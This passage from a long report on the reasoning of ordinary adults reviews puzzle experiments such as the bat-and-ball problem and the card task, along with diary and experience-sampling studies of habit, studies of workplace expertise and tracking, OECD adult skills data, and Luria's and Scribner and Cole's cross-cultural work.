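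This is evidence against the idea that people are merely lazy. Even with the ordinary bonus, students spent an average of over two and a half minutes on each bat-and-ball-type question, including time spent reading the instructions, which is plenty of time to check whether two prices add up. They also didn't seem to realize they were doing badly, since they rated their confidence at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the card tasks and the reflection questions.

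Enke and colleagues think that many people lacked the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder doesn't provide it. Stanovich would call this a gap in "mindware", the stock of rules and strategies that people have to learn. Money helped most with the bat and ball, which makes sense because anyone who doubts the answer of 10 cents can disprove it by adding. Someone who believes the green card matters can think about it for a long time without finding out why it doesn't.

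### Talking it over

Discussion improves performance on the card task much more than money does. David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the abstract version to American undergraduates in 1998. About 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 70% of the groups that discussed it from the start and 75% of all groups.

Perhaps each successful group simply had one clever member whom the others copied. If a proportion $p$ of people can solve the task alone, the chance that a random group of $n$ people includes at least one of them is

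$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each person solves the task alone with probability $p = 0.09$, a group of five would include a solver only 38% of the time. A group would need about fifteen members to include one 75% of the time, and these groups were much smaller. So some groups must have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone, perhaps because one person saw why the green card was useless and another saw why the brown one was useful.

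Later experiments found smaller but still large gains from working in groups. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu reported 9% for individuals and 50% for groups in 2007, and Hugo Mercier and colleagues reported 20% and 63% in 2016. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and a colleague gave people a puzzle of the same type as the one about Jack, Anne and George. People answered first alone and then in groups, and again did better in groups. The arguments they exchanged mattered most, not how confident each member was.

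Experts misjudged the size of these effects. Enke and colleagues asked 68 researchers and Harvard students to predict their results. On average, they forecast that the very large bonus would improve performance by about a quarter, which was too high. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that even psychologists who study reasoning underestimated how much discussion would help.

However, Moshman points out that groups can be less rational than their members, depending on their size and how they function. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked Argentinian undergraduates whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. People tend to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion. For example, "All buses are vehicles, and some vehicles are electric, so some buses are electric" seems valid, but the electric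 vehicles might all be cars. In the first study, with 239 students, groups did better than individuals overall but were not significantly better at judging invalid arguments. If everyone in a group already believes the conclusion, they may not think to object.

When a group of five solves a problem, one member may have done the reasoning while the other four simply agreed. To find out whether the others understood the solution, we would have to give the members new problems afterwards. Maciejovsky and Budescu report in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* that what people learned on the card task carried over to new reasoning problems. That is a good sign that ordinary people can understand the solution, even though few of them find it.

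### Short lessons and first answers

Teaching has a similar effect. In 2021 Esther Boissin, Wim De Neys and colleagues briefly explained the bat-and-ball problem to people, then tested them on similar problems with different goods and prices. Most people got them right. In a further study, the improvement was still there two months later.

After only a few minutes of explanation, people solved new examples on their own, so they already had the capacity to do so. But the new examples closely resembled the old ones, and someone who has learned to be careful with "costs $1 more than" may not have become more careful with anything else.

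Boissin and her colleagues also tested where the improvement came from by having people answer each problem twice. The first time, people had to answer very quickly while keeping a pattern in memory, which left them little chance to deliberate. Then they saw the problem again and could take as long as they liked. After the lesson, most of those who had been getting the problem wrong got it right on the first, hurried attempt. If the lesson had taught people to stop and correct themselves, their first answers should have stayed wrong.

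De Neys and Bence Bago had already used this two-response method on people without any training. They found that many of those who ended up with the right answer had given it straight away, so a correct answer does not prove that someone deliberated. This does not fit the usual account, in which slow thinking corrects a quick wrong answer. Such corrections do sometimes happen. Frederick noticed that people had often crossed out "10 cents" and written "5 cents" beside it, but never the other way round.

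We shouldn't make too much of these fast correct answers, because most untrained people still get the problem wrong both times. They may have some sense that they are wrong, though. In an earlier experiment by De Neys and colleagues, only 21% of participants solved the bat-and-ball problem, and almost everyone else said 10 cents. Those who got it wrong were less confident in their answer than in their answer to a version without the trap. This is hard to reconcile with the 92% in Frederick's study, unless people can feel slightly unsure of an answer and still assume that nearly everyone would give it.

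### Three explanations

Kahneman and Amos Tversky began the best-known programme of research on such mistakes in the 1970s. They proposed that people can't do all the calculations ideal reasoning would need, so they rely on mental shortcuts, which produce predictable errors. In Kahneman's later version, fast thinking produces the answer of 10 cents and slow thinking fails to correct it. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird explain the card task in a similar way. Khemlani (2018) reports in *50 years of the selection task* that they think people pick cards that match the rule by intuition, but need to deliberate to look for a card that would break it.

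This account predicts very well which wrong answer people will give, but it is less good at explaining who gets the right one. If slow thinking were the remedy, students who thought 39% longer should have improved on more than one type of problem, and fewer people should get the bat-and-ball problem right at the first attempt. A supporter could plausibly reply that slow thinking helps only those who have learned the relevant rule, but that would mean much of the difficulty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than a reluctance to think.

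The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent decades arguing against Kahneman and Tversky. He argues that simple rules are often the best way to decide, provided they suit the environment. For example, someone who recognises the name of only one of two foreign cities, and guesses that it is the bigger one, will usually be right. In his view, people look foolish in the laboratory because psychologists take a rule out of the environment it suits, or present information in a form that nobody meets in ordinary life, such as using percentages, a recent invention, instead of the counts of cases that people have always used.

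The Nairobi results give Gigerenzer's theory some support. Across all levels of pay, 11% of answers to the screening problems were right when the figures were percentages, compared with 26% when they were numbers of people. The results for the drinking rule also fit the theory. But even with numbers of people and a diagram, three quarters of the answers were wrong. Mistakes on the bat-and-ball problem are also hard to explain with the theory, because the problem involves only two prices, with no percentages or uncertainty.

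Ralph Hertwig, who shares much of Gigerenzer's outlook, also complains that research on biases has relied mostly on a method that rules out practice and learning from experience. A shopkeeper who undercharges for balls will find out when she counts the till, whereas someone who writes "10 cents" on a questionnaire isn't told that the answer is wrong. This is a fair criticism of one-off puzzles, but several studies have found that people who have taken the Cognitive Reflection Test before score only slightly higher, presumably because nobody told them what they got wrong.

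Mercier and Dan Sperber start from the success of groups and argue that reasoning evolved so that people could find reasons to persuade others and judge the reasons others gave them. A person alone with the card task picks the 8 and the green card, finds a plausible reason and stops, because nobody is there to disagree. In a group, someone disagrees, and the members are better at finding faults in each other's reasons than in their own.

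This theory explains better than any other why talking helps more than money. It also explains why a short lesson works, since a lesson is an argument from somebody else. But Maciejovsky and Budescu found that people learned just as much about the card task in competitive auctions, where they had no shared goal and no ordinary discussion. They attributed this to payoff feedback and pooled information. So argument is evidently not the only way to get people to a better answer. The theory also does little to explain why most people can solve the drinking version alone, or why some people see at once that the ball costs 5 cents. And plenty of useful reasoning is solitary. The dispatcher, for example, worked out which van to use before she had anyone to persuade.

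These theories are less opposed than their supporters sometimes suggest. The same person could have misleading intuitions, do better with a more natural format, and need a colleague to point out her mistake. According to all three, a person who fails a puzzle may reason well in other conditions, though the theories differ on which conditions.

### Whether biases show that people are stupid

Experimental History's *The radical idea that people aren't stupid*, an essay by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, argues that cognitive biases are like visual illusions. When two equal circles look different in size, nobody decides that humans are bad at seeing. Psychologists designed the picture to expose the tricks that the visual system uses to see well. Mastroianni thinks that popular accounts of this research, which tend to conclude that people are idiots, get it backwards, and that biases are interesting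 because the mind usually works. People learn languages just by listening, walk over uneven ground and read each other's faces, and the species has survived for more than 300,000 years.

Mastroianni also suggests three reasons why we so readily believe that other people are stupid. We assume that we see the world as it is, so anyone who disagrees must be missing something. People we don't know seem simpler than people we do. And we blame a stranger's mistakes on her character but our own on the situation. For example, at 19 Mastroianni got into an unmarked car with a woman who had offered him a taxi at a New York airport, and planned to grab the wheel and crash if she tried to rob him. It still feels to him like a stupid situation rather than something a stupid person did.

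The comparison with vision is a good answer to anyone who thinks a list of biases proves general stupidity. Frederick's banana and bagel problem is rather like a picture with the misleading lines removed. But most of the abilities Mastroianni lists are perception, memory and movement. These are impressive but mainly fast and automatic, and someone could have them all and still be poor at working out a new problem. Our survival doesn't show that we reason well either, since many animals that can't reason about prices have survived for longer than we have.

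Unlike the bat-and-ball error, an optical illusion can persist however much it is explained. The circles still look unequal after we have measured them, whereas a short lesson on the bat and ball changes even people's first impressions. On the other hand, most of us would trust a ruler over our eyes if we had one, but many of the Nairobi students still answered 10 even though they had everything they needed to check their answers and a month's income at stake.

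### Problems people know and care about

Performance on the puzzles is somewhat related to ordinary decisions. Frederick asked people whether they would take $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, a choice in which waiting earns the equivalent of about 280% a year. Among people who had answered all three reflection questions correctly, 60% chose to wait, compared with 35% of those who had answered none correctly. The low scorers would also pay about twice as much to have a book delivered overnight. But the two groups made similar choices about whether to delay having a tooth pulled or wait for a longer massage, and both thought they procrastinated more than their peers. Nearly all of these choices were hypothetical.

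A psychologist who sets a puzzle does much of the reasoning in advance by choosing the question, removing everything irrelevant and making sure that there is an answer. When the van broke down, the dispatcher had to work out for herself that the sofa was the thing to move and that the customer might not mind waiting. But she also knew a great deal that helped, such as which drivers would agree to a detour. People given a card puzzle have no such knowledge, and no reason to care which colours are on the cards.

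Knowing and caring about a subject can make people reason better or worse. Familiarity helps them catch underage drinkers, but it also leads them to accept a bad argument about electric buses. A student who turns over the green card for a psychologist might later suspect that her flatmate is lying about having paid the rent. We can't tell from her score on the card task whether she would reason much better then, because she knows what a bank statement would show and badly wants to find out, or look only for signs that he is guilty, because she is already annoyed with him.

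## Records of what people do and think each day

Puzzle experiments show how people reason when a psychologist gives them a problem. To find out how often people reason when nobody asks them to, researchers have to study their ordinary days, which they do mainly in two ways. In a diary study, people write down what they are doing at set times. In experience sampling, the researcher prompts them at random moments, usually by phone, so that they can't prepare. Neither method requires people to remember a whole week, but both rely on them to describe themselves correctly.

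### How much of the day is habit

In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at Texas A&M University wristwatches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students noted what they were doing and thinking, how often they had done the same thing in the past month, and whether they usually did it in the same place. Seventy students kept the diary for one day and listed one activity per chime. Another 209 kept it for two days and could list several per chime.

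The researchers counted an activity as a habit if the student did it almost every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of activities in the first study and 43% in the second. *Habits Across the Lifespan* (Quinn and Wood, 2005) used the same method with 100 adults aged 17 to 79, recruited through a fitness club. Habits made up 47% of their activities, and older people's days were no more habitual than younger people's.

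Because this rule doesn't take thinking into account, a novelist who writes at the same desk every morning counts as having a habit of writing novels, which is true in a way but reveals little about how much she thinks as she writes. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* instead defines a habit by how regularly someone does a thing when it is possible, so going to mass every Christmas Eve is as much a habit as turning off the lights on leaving a room.

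Wood and colleagues found that students thought less about what they were doing during habits than during other activities. They were thinking about it 40% of the time during habits in the first study and 44% in the second, compared with 70% and 60% during other activities. So people still think about their habits a fair amount of the time. When the students' thoughts were elsewhere, they could still be thinking about something else, as in the paper's example of somebody driving home while thinking about a coming maths test.

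In *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) prompted 105 adults in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. Each time, people reported what they were doing, whether they had started it without thinking, whether they were carrying it out automatically, and whether they intended to do it. Habit had started 65% of the activities and helped to carry out 88%, and 76% matched the person's intentions.

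The 88% means very little because, according to Silicon Canals, an activity counted if habit helped with any part of it. A runner watching carefully for the next turning on an unfamiliar route still moves her legs without thinking about them. It is hard to imagine an adult activity that wouldn't qualify. The 65% is more interesting because it concerns how people came to do one thing rather than another.

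Even that figure depends on where the researchers divided a scale. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe the same 3,755 reports. People rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had decided to do something "automatically" and "without thinking". The average was 4.34, slightly on the automatic side of the midpoint. The researchers recruited the sample through social media, and 71% of it was female.

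McLaurin and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the variation in these ratings was between different moments in the same person's week. Nearly everybody both acts out of habit and thinks, and relies on habit slightly more when sleepy, so it would be a mistake to divide people into two groups on this basis. In Rebar (2025), *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, the study's lead author adds that only two of the 105 people said they always acted intentionally and never out of habit.

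### Habits that carry out earlier decisions

The figure for intentions matters because a habit can come from a decision someone made long ago. Suppose one of the dispatcher's vans once ran out of fuel, and she resolved to check the gauge before handing over the keys. Six years later she does it without thinking. If a study prompted her at that moment, it would correctly record the check as automatic, but she still has a good reason of her own for doing it.

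Experiments on "if-then" plans show that people can deliberately set up something like automatic behaviour. Someone who wants to remember her tablets decides in advance that when she finishes breakfast, she will take them, and finishing breakfast then triggers the action. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found that they improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. So automatic behaviour may result from deliberate reasoning, and may be one of the better ways to make sure that reasoning has an effect.

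The 2025 study also shows how often habit and intention coincided. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025) gives the share of activities that were both habitual and intentional, and Silicon Canals gives two of the other shares. The last cell is 100% minus those three shares.

| | Matched an intention | Did not match an intention |
|---|---|---|
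| Started by habit | 46% | 17% |
| Not started by habit | 30% | about 7% |

(The first row adds up to 63% and not 65%, perhaps because of rounding or a different way of averaging.)

The university takes the 46% to suggest that people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt habits that don't. The figure alone can't show that, because if habit and intention were unrelated, we would still expect 63% of 76%, or about 48% of activities, to be both habitual and intended. Habitual activities in fact matched an intention slightly less often than the rest, at 73% against 81%. But 73% is still a large majority, which refutes the idea that people normally don't intend their habitual acts.

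A critic can fairly point out that if 17% of activities are habits that serve no current goal, they add up to a lot over a lifetime. *How much of our life is lived on autopilot?* (Young, 2025) gives the example of someone who is trying to give up snacks but takes a bar of chocolate from the cupboard without thinking.

A defender, on the other hand, shouldn't attribute the whole 46% to past reasoning. The dispatcher's drive to work would go in the top left of the table, though she has never compared routes. An intention may come from imitation or convenience as easily as from thought, and none of these studies examined where people's intentions came from.

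A single activity can also involve both habit and thought. The dispatcher opens the day's schedule at eight out of habit, then has to think about what is in it. *Some habits are more work than others* reports that people used more deliberate strategies to keep themselves on track as an activity became more complex, even when habit had started it. For the most complex activities, people used these strategies to the same extent whether or not habit had started them. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) likewise reject the assumption that behaviour must be either wholly directed by goals or wholly unaffected by them.

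### Where people's thoughts go

Habit may leave the mind free for much of the day, and *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (Killingsworth and Gilbert, 2010) measured how often it wanders. The study used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults at random moments, "Are you thinking about something other than what you're currently doing?" They said yes 46.9% of the time overall, and at least 30% of the time during every activity except making love.

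This result became famous as proof that people spend half their lives not paying attention. *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?* (Seli, Beaty and colleagues, 2018) tested whether it depended on the yes-or-no question. Two groups of students answered prompts for a week. Those who could only answer yes or no said their minds had wandered 40% of the time. The others chose from five answers, from completely focused on what they were doing to completely focused on something else. They were at least slightly distracted 60% of the time, but completely elsewhere only 12% of the time. The rate of mind-wandering can therefore fall almost anywhere between 12% and 60%, depending on how much distraction counts.

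The question also doesn't distinguish useful thoughts from useless ones. If the dispatcher spends her drive working out which van to send north, she is mind-wandering by this definition but also reasoning. Killingsworth and Gilbert say that the ability to think about what isn't happening lets people learn, reason and plan, though they found that people were less happy when their minds wandered.

Studies of what people think about are more informative. In *Everyday Thoughts in Time*, Baumeister, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) contacted two samples of ordinary adults at random moments, one for three days and the other for fourteen, and collected about 9,000 reports of their most recent thought. People often thought about the present and quite often about the future, but rarely about the past. Martin Seligman and John Tierney, who described this research in *The New York Times* in 2017, wrote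 that people thought about the future three times as often as the past.

*Frequency, characteristics and functions of future-oriented thoughts in daily life* (D'Argembeau, Renaud and Van der Linden, 2011) found that people used thoughts about the future to plan actions and make decisions, among other things. Thoughts about the near future were more specific and more often about planning. Barsics cites the study's estimate that a young adult might have sixty thoughts about the future in a typical day, or one every sixteen minutes. A review, *On the Nature of Everyday Prospection*, also supports the view that planning is the most frequent way people imagine the future.

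This is some evidence that ordinary people plan without prompting throughout the day, but it doesn't show how well they plan. "I must get milk on the way home" is a plan, and so is a comparison of three ways to pay off a loan, but only the second requires much reasoning. A person could have sixty thoughts like the first every day without ever considering whether she is in the right job.

### The claim that nearly everything is automatic

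Some psychologists have put the share of automatic behaviour much higher. In 1899 William James guessed that it was at least 99%. A century later, John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand argued in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being* that most of everyday life depends on mental processes that our surroundings trigger without our awareness, rather than on conscious choices. The claim that around 95% of behaviour happens without deliberation comes from this paper, according to Wood and colleagues, who call the claim speculation.

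Bargh and Chartrand took the 95% figure from Roy Baumeister and his colleagues, who had suggested in 1998 that the conscious self directs only about 5% of what people do. Baumeister's group inferred this, without counting any behaviour, from a theory that self-control uses up a limited supply of mental energy and so can't be exercised often. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested a standard version of that theory on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero, so the reason for expecting a high number is now in doubt.

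Bargh and Chartrand had other evidence, including experiments on priming, in which a word or image affects what someone does next without her noticing. In the most famous experiment, from 1996, Bargh and two colleagues had students rearrange jumbled words into sentences. Students who got words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", afterwards walked down the corridor more slowly than the others. This suggested that our surroundings might be affecting our behaviour all the time.

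Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in Brussels in 2012 with 120 people, timing them with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no difference in walking speed. They then ran it again and told the experimenters what to expect. People slowed down only when the experimenters expected them to, so the experimenters had probably influenced them unintentionally.

Another well-known study reported that people who thought about professors got 13% more trivia questions right than people who thought about football hooligans. In 2018 a group of 23 laboratories repeated it with 4,493 people and found a difference of 0.14%.

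Not every kind of priming has failed. People recognise the word "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor", and a 2016 review of 133 studies by Evan Weingarten and colleagues found that priming people with words had a modest average effect on their behaviour. The effect was stronger when the words concerned a goal that people valued, which suggests that the words remind people of their goals more than they control them. Unpublished failures may also have inflated this average.

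The failed replications therefore remove the most dramatic support for the strong claim, but they don't affect the evidence on habit. Someone can reach for the kettle in a familiar kitchen because she has done it there many times, which is quite different from walking differently after reading a stranger's word list. Habit accounts for an estimated third to two thirds of everyday activity, depending on the definition, and we have no good reason to believe the figure is 95%.

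### The trouble with asking people

Nearly all of this evidence consists of what people say about themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson gave the classic reasons for distrusting such reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they cited qualities such as the knit and the weave. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the researchers suggested it.

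Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and that they mostly explain themselves by giving whatever reason seems plausible, as an observer would. If they are right, a person who says she meant to do something may have invented the intention afterwards, and the 76% in the 2025 study could be too high. But it could also be too low for some activities, since a person may forget why she adopted a useful habit.

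The conclusion was too sweeping. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that in many of the experiments each person had seen only one version of the materials. However well people knew their own minds, they couldn't have known what difference another version would make. Ben Newell and David Shanks, in a 2014 review, also questioned the stocking experiment. Shoppers may have gone along the row from left to right, preferring each new pair if it seemed at least as good as the last. They would then have chosen the rightmost pair because of a judgment about quality, which is roughly the reason they gave.

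Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are thinking while they are thinking it, but are much less reliable when they explain afterwards why they did something. By this standard, we should trust a student who writes that she was thinking about a maths test more than one who says that she acted "without thinking". Automatic behaviour is especially hard to ask about because, as *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* points out, a person has to reflect on what she is doing to report it, so the question may interrupt the automatic process.

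### Reasoning in familiar work

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by watching people work and checking whether reasoning would explain what they do. Sylvia Scribner did this in the early 1980s at a dairy in Baltimore. The men who assembled orders in the cold store used a form that listed each order in cases and single cartons. A case held sixteen quarts, so an order for ten quarts might appear as "1 − 6", meaning one case minus six quarts.

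The obvious way to fill this order is to remove six cartons from a full case, but if a part-filled case nearby holds eight quarts, adding two is much quicker, and if one holds eleven, the assembler need only take one out. Scribner found that experienced assemblers constantly switched between such methods and usually found the one that required moving the fewest cartons. They did the conversions in their heads, even though different products came in cases of different sizes. When she set up the same task for office workers and school pupils, the pupils mostly followed the form literally.

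The assemblers were among the least educated people at the dairy, and their skill at filling orders was unrelated to their school grades or arithmetic scores. They are unusually good evidence about ordinary adults because nobody had picked them for their intelligence. A study that prompted them at random moments would have misclassified their work as habit. They did the same job in the same cold store every night, which meets the 2002 rule for a habit, and many of them would probably have said they weren't thinking about it.

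By the time Scribner observed them, the workers may have learned to recognise solutions through practice, since there are a limited number of ways to fill a milk crate. The study shows that ordinary workers can find efficient solutions in a job they know well, but not that they could do so in an unfamiliar one. The pupils' literal approach suggests that newcomers don't start out with this flexibility.

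Stephen Ceci and Jeffrey Liker studied a harder task in *A Day at the Races* (1986). They recruited thirty men who had gone to harness races regularly for years, and classed fourteen as experts because they were very good at predicting the odds at the start of a race. Each man compared fifty pairs of imaginary horses, using facts such as past speeds, the drivers and the state of the track. The experts combined as many as seven kinds of information and let one fact change the importance of another. For example, a slow finish counted for less if the horse had been stuck on the outside of the track.

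The experts' average IQ was about 100, the same as the non-experts'. The men's IQs had no clear connection with how complex their reasoning was, and experts with IQs in the low 80s reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with IQs in the 120s. This is evidence that someone with an average IQ, or one well below average, can handle a complicated problem.

Douglas Detterman and Kathleen Spry soon criticised the study's methods, and the sample was small. With fourteen experts, an observed correlation of zero between IQ and skill would be compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to +0.5. The experts were also predicting the odds, which depend on how other people bet, so they may not have been good at predicting winners. Ceci and Liker had looked for people who excelled at predicting odds, so we don't know how many of the other regulars could have learned to do it.

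A follow-up raises more doubt about generality. Ceci and Ana Ruiz gave two of the experts, one with a high IQ and one with a low IQ, a task about share prices that had the same underlying structure as the one about horses. Neither man transferred much of his skill to the new task, even after hundreds of attempts. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the usual finding that expertise doesn't transfer to other fields.

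Tracking is a better test of reasoning about the unfamiliar, because no two hunts are the same. Louis Liebenberg, who hunted with trackers in the Kalahari, described their methods in *The Art of Tracking* (1990). A hunter can follow an animal's prints across soft sand, but on hard ground he may find only a scuff or a bent stem. He uses these signs and what he knows about the animal to work out what it was doing and where it was probably going, then walks ahead to a place where it should have left tracks. If there are none, he has to think of another explanation. Liebenberg argues that scientists reason this way too, since the hunter forms a hypothesis about something he can't see, predicts what else should be true, and checks.

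Good trackers are accurate. Philip Stander and colleagues tested four Ju/'hoan hunters in Namibia against animals whose identity and movements the researchers already knew, and reported in 1997 that the hunters were right in 98% of 569 cases. Accuracy alone doesn't prove that they reasoned, since long practice might let a hunter recognise a leopard's print quickly, without reasoning it out. Liebenberg's stronger evidence is that hunters gave reasons for their interpretations, argued about them and changed their minds. But this comes from his own observations and conversations, and he was looking for signs of scientific thinking.

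We may learn more about ordinary people from tracking than from the racetrack, because few people take up going to the races, whereas nearly every boy in a community that lives by hunting learns to track. Some become much better at it than others, and speculative tracking is the hardest kind to learn. The hunters also start out knowing an enormous amount about the land and its animals, much of it learned from their elders. Nobody has shown that a man who can deduce where a wounded kudu went would reason equally well about a broken-down van.

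## Tests of whole populations, and the part played by schooling and culture

Scribner's dairy workers and the Kalahari trackers were good at familiar problems, but neither group represents adults in general. The best evidence on the median adult comes from the Survey of Adult Skills, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. According to International Education News' *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need?* (2024), 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies took the test in the 2023 round.

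### Where the median adult scores

The survey tests literacy, numeracy and what the OECD calls adaptive problem solving, which means reaching a goal in a changing situation when no method is immediately available. That is close to this report's definition of general intelligence.

The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes some sample tasks. In one, the person uses an interactive map to find the fastest way to take a child to school on time, buy groceries and get home by a set hour, and then has to change the route when obstacles appear. In a numeracy task, somebody has used an online calculator to work out how many rolls of wallpaper a room needs but has typed in something wrong, and the person has to find and correct the mistake. In an easy literacy task, the person has to find the sentence in a short text that gives the moisture level at which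 crackers go soft.

Scores run from 0 to 500, and the OECD divides them into levels. Its *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives the average share of adults at each level across OECD member countries.

| Level | Literacy | Numeracy | Adaptive problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 1 | 17% | 16% | 22% |
| 2 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| 3 | 31% | 31% | 27% |
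| 4 or above | 12% | 14% | 5% |

The median adult is at Level 2 in every column, since the shares added up from the bottom pass 50% there. At Level 2 in problem solving, people can carry out a solution with several steps if there is one main thing to get right and little to distract them. They can adapt to a change if it is obvious and nothing else changes at the same time. Problems with several constraints or several goals belong to Level 3, which only about a third of adults reach.

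This makes it harder to treat the dispatcher as typical, because her van problem had several constraints. But the levels aren't strict limits. The OECD places people at the difficulty where they would succeed about two times in three, so someone at Level 2 will also solve some Level 3 problems. The dispatcher also knew her vans and drivers, whereas the survey deliberately avoids problems that need specialised knowledge.

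About a quarter of adults are at Level 1 or below in literacy, about a quarter in numeracy, and 29% in problem solving. The OECD's *Do adults have the skills they need to thrive* also reports that 18% are at Level 1 or below in all three. People at Level 1 in literacy can find information on a page when the question points to it plainly, but they struggle with longer texts that contain distractions.

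The median also depends heavily on the country. More than half of Chilean adults score at Level 1 or below in each skill, while the average Finn scores at Level 3 in literacy and numeracy. Most of the world's adults live in countries that didn't take part, many of which have less schooling than Chile, so the median human would probably score below the OECD's median adult.

### Limited capacity or limited training

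A low score may have causes other than poor reasoning. The test is on a tablet and mostly in writing, so a person who reads badly may not understand the problem they are asked to solve. An earlier version of the survey tested problem solving only on computers. In some countries more than half the sample had no score because they weren't used to computers or had poor computer skills, so the OECD replaced that test. The 2023 averages still include people who didn't speak the language of the test well enough to take it, so an engineer who had just moved to Norway could count as a low scorer.

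Schooling makes a large difference. Adults with a degree or similar qualification scored 33 points higher in literacy than those who had only finished upper secondary school, who scored 43 points higher than those who hadn't finished it. The two gaps add up to about one and a half levels. Some of this difference must exist because people who find reading easy stay in education longer. But in 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies designed to rule this out, for example by looking at what happened when governments raised the school-leaving age. Across more than 600,000 people, they found that an extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points.

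The experts who designed the numeracy test removed the word "ability" from their definition of numeracy because it seemed to imply an innate gift that some people lack. They believe all adults can learn mathematics and use it in their lives. They may be right, but the survey didn't test this. Testing it would require teaching the low scorers for a few months and then retesting them on new problems.

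Changes over time also suggest that scores depend on more than innate capacity. International Education News reports that since the first round began in 2011, literacy has risen only in Finland and Denmark and has stayed level or fallen everywhere else, with the largest falls among the weakest readers. Human brains can't have evolved noticeably in twelve years. Migration can change the population, but the OECD's *Editorial* describes the changes that coincided with migration as relatively small.

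### White bears in Uzbekistan

In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria studied people with no schooling in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia. Villages there were getting their first schools and collective farms, so he could compare neighbours who had and hadn't come into contact with them. His groups ranged from women in remote villages who couldn't read to women at a teachers' college. Luria explains in *The Making of Mind* that ordinary tests would have made people suspicious, so his team talked with them at length in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the problems as if they were riddles.

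Illiterate village women named geometric figures after objects such as a tent, a bracelet or a mirror, while the students used geometric terms. One peasant said two round figures were not alike because one was a coin and the other a moon. When Luria's team suggested grouping everyday objects by abstract category, many villagers replied that only a stupid person would do that.

The best-known problem was a syllogism, an argument whose conclusion follows from two premises. As *Enduring contributions* recounts it, Luria's team told people that every bear in the snowy far north is white and that Novaya Zemlya lies in that region, then asked what colour the bears of Novaya Zemlya are. Villagers who couldn't read tended to say that they had never been to the north and that the questioner should ask somebody who had. They did better with familiar subjects. People who had attended even a short course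 usually said that the bears were white.

Luria concluded that new ways of living and working had changed how people thought. But Scribner later pointed out that people who answer as the villagers did are reasoning from a rule of their own, that one shouldn't make claims about things one hasn't seen. They reject the premises and reason correctly from what they do accept. The villagers may also have been cautious because the campaign to collectivise farming was in full swing, as Cole (1976) notes in a *Foreword* to Luria's book, and it was a bad time to commit oneself to a stranger's statements. The groups differed in more than schooling, too, since the villagers who became farm leaders may have been unusually quick or willing to please officials.

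A later experiment supports Scribner. In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris gave unschooled adults in Brazil syllogisms with unfamiliar premises, and found that they reasoned better when the story was set on another planet. Such a story is obviously made up, so listeners can't object that nobody reliable has told them about the planet. Changing the setting doesn't teach anyone logic, so these adults must already have been able to draw the conclusion.

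Luria's colleagues advised him to repeat the study forty years later. Glozman writes in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia* that Luria saw no point, because he thought education would have removed the differences.

### Reading without school

Luria's students had both learned to read and been to school, so his study couldn't separate the effects of the two. Scribner and Michael Cole were able to separate them by studying the Vai of Liberia, who invented their own script in the nineteenth century and learn it outside school, from friends and relatives. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports that between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could read the script. They used it for letters, business accounts and lists of what each person had brought to a funeral.

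Scribner and Cole tested more than 700 Vai adults on sorting, reasoning and other skills. Those with more years of school did better, but those who knew only the Vai script did no better than people who couldn't read. Literacy did help with tasks close to what people used it for. People who wrote letters, for example, were better at explaining a board game to someone who couldn't see it.

They took this to mean that school gives people practice in treating each problem as an example of a general type, as most psychological tests also require. They didn't assume people would use the skill elsewhere. Luria thought the change was much deeper. One of the Vai results doesn't fit either account neatly. Spinuzzi (2018), summarising Scribner and Cole's book on the project, reports that only living in a town was consistently linked to sorting objects by abstract category.

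The narrower interpretation seems better supported, because a general change in thinking should have affected more than the tasks people had practised. If it is correct, a low score on an abstract test is weak evidence that an unschooled person can't reason, and a high score from a schooled person is weaker evidence of general ability than it looks, since she has spent ten years or more practising for such tests.

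### How many adults reach Piaget's last stage

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that nearly everyone learned abstract reasoning in adolescence. In formal operations, the last stage of development in his theory, a person can list the possibilities in a problem and test them systematically. In one of his tasks, people have to find out what determines how fast a pendulum swings. Someone at this stage changes the length of the string while keeping the weight and the push the same, then changes the weight alone, and so on. A younger child changes several things at once and so cannot tell which one matters.

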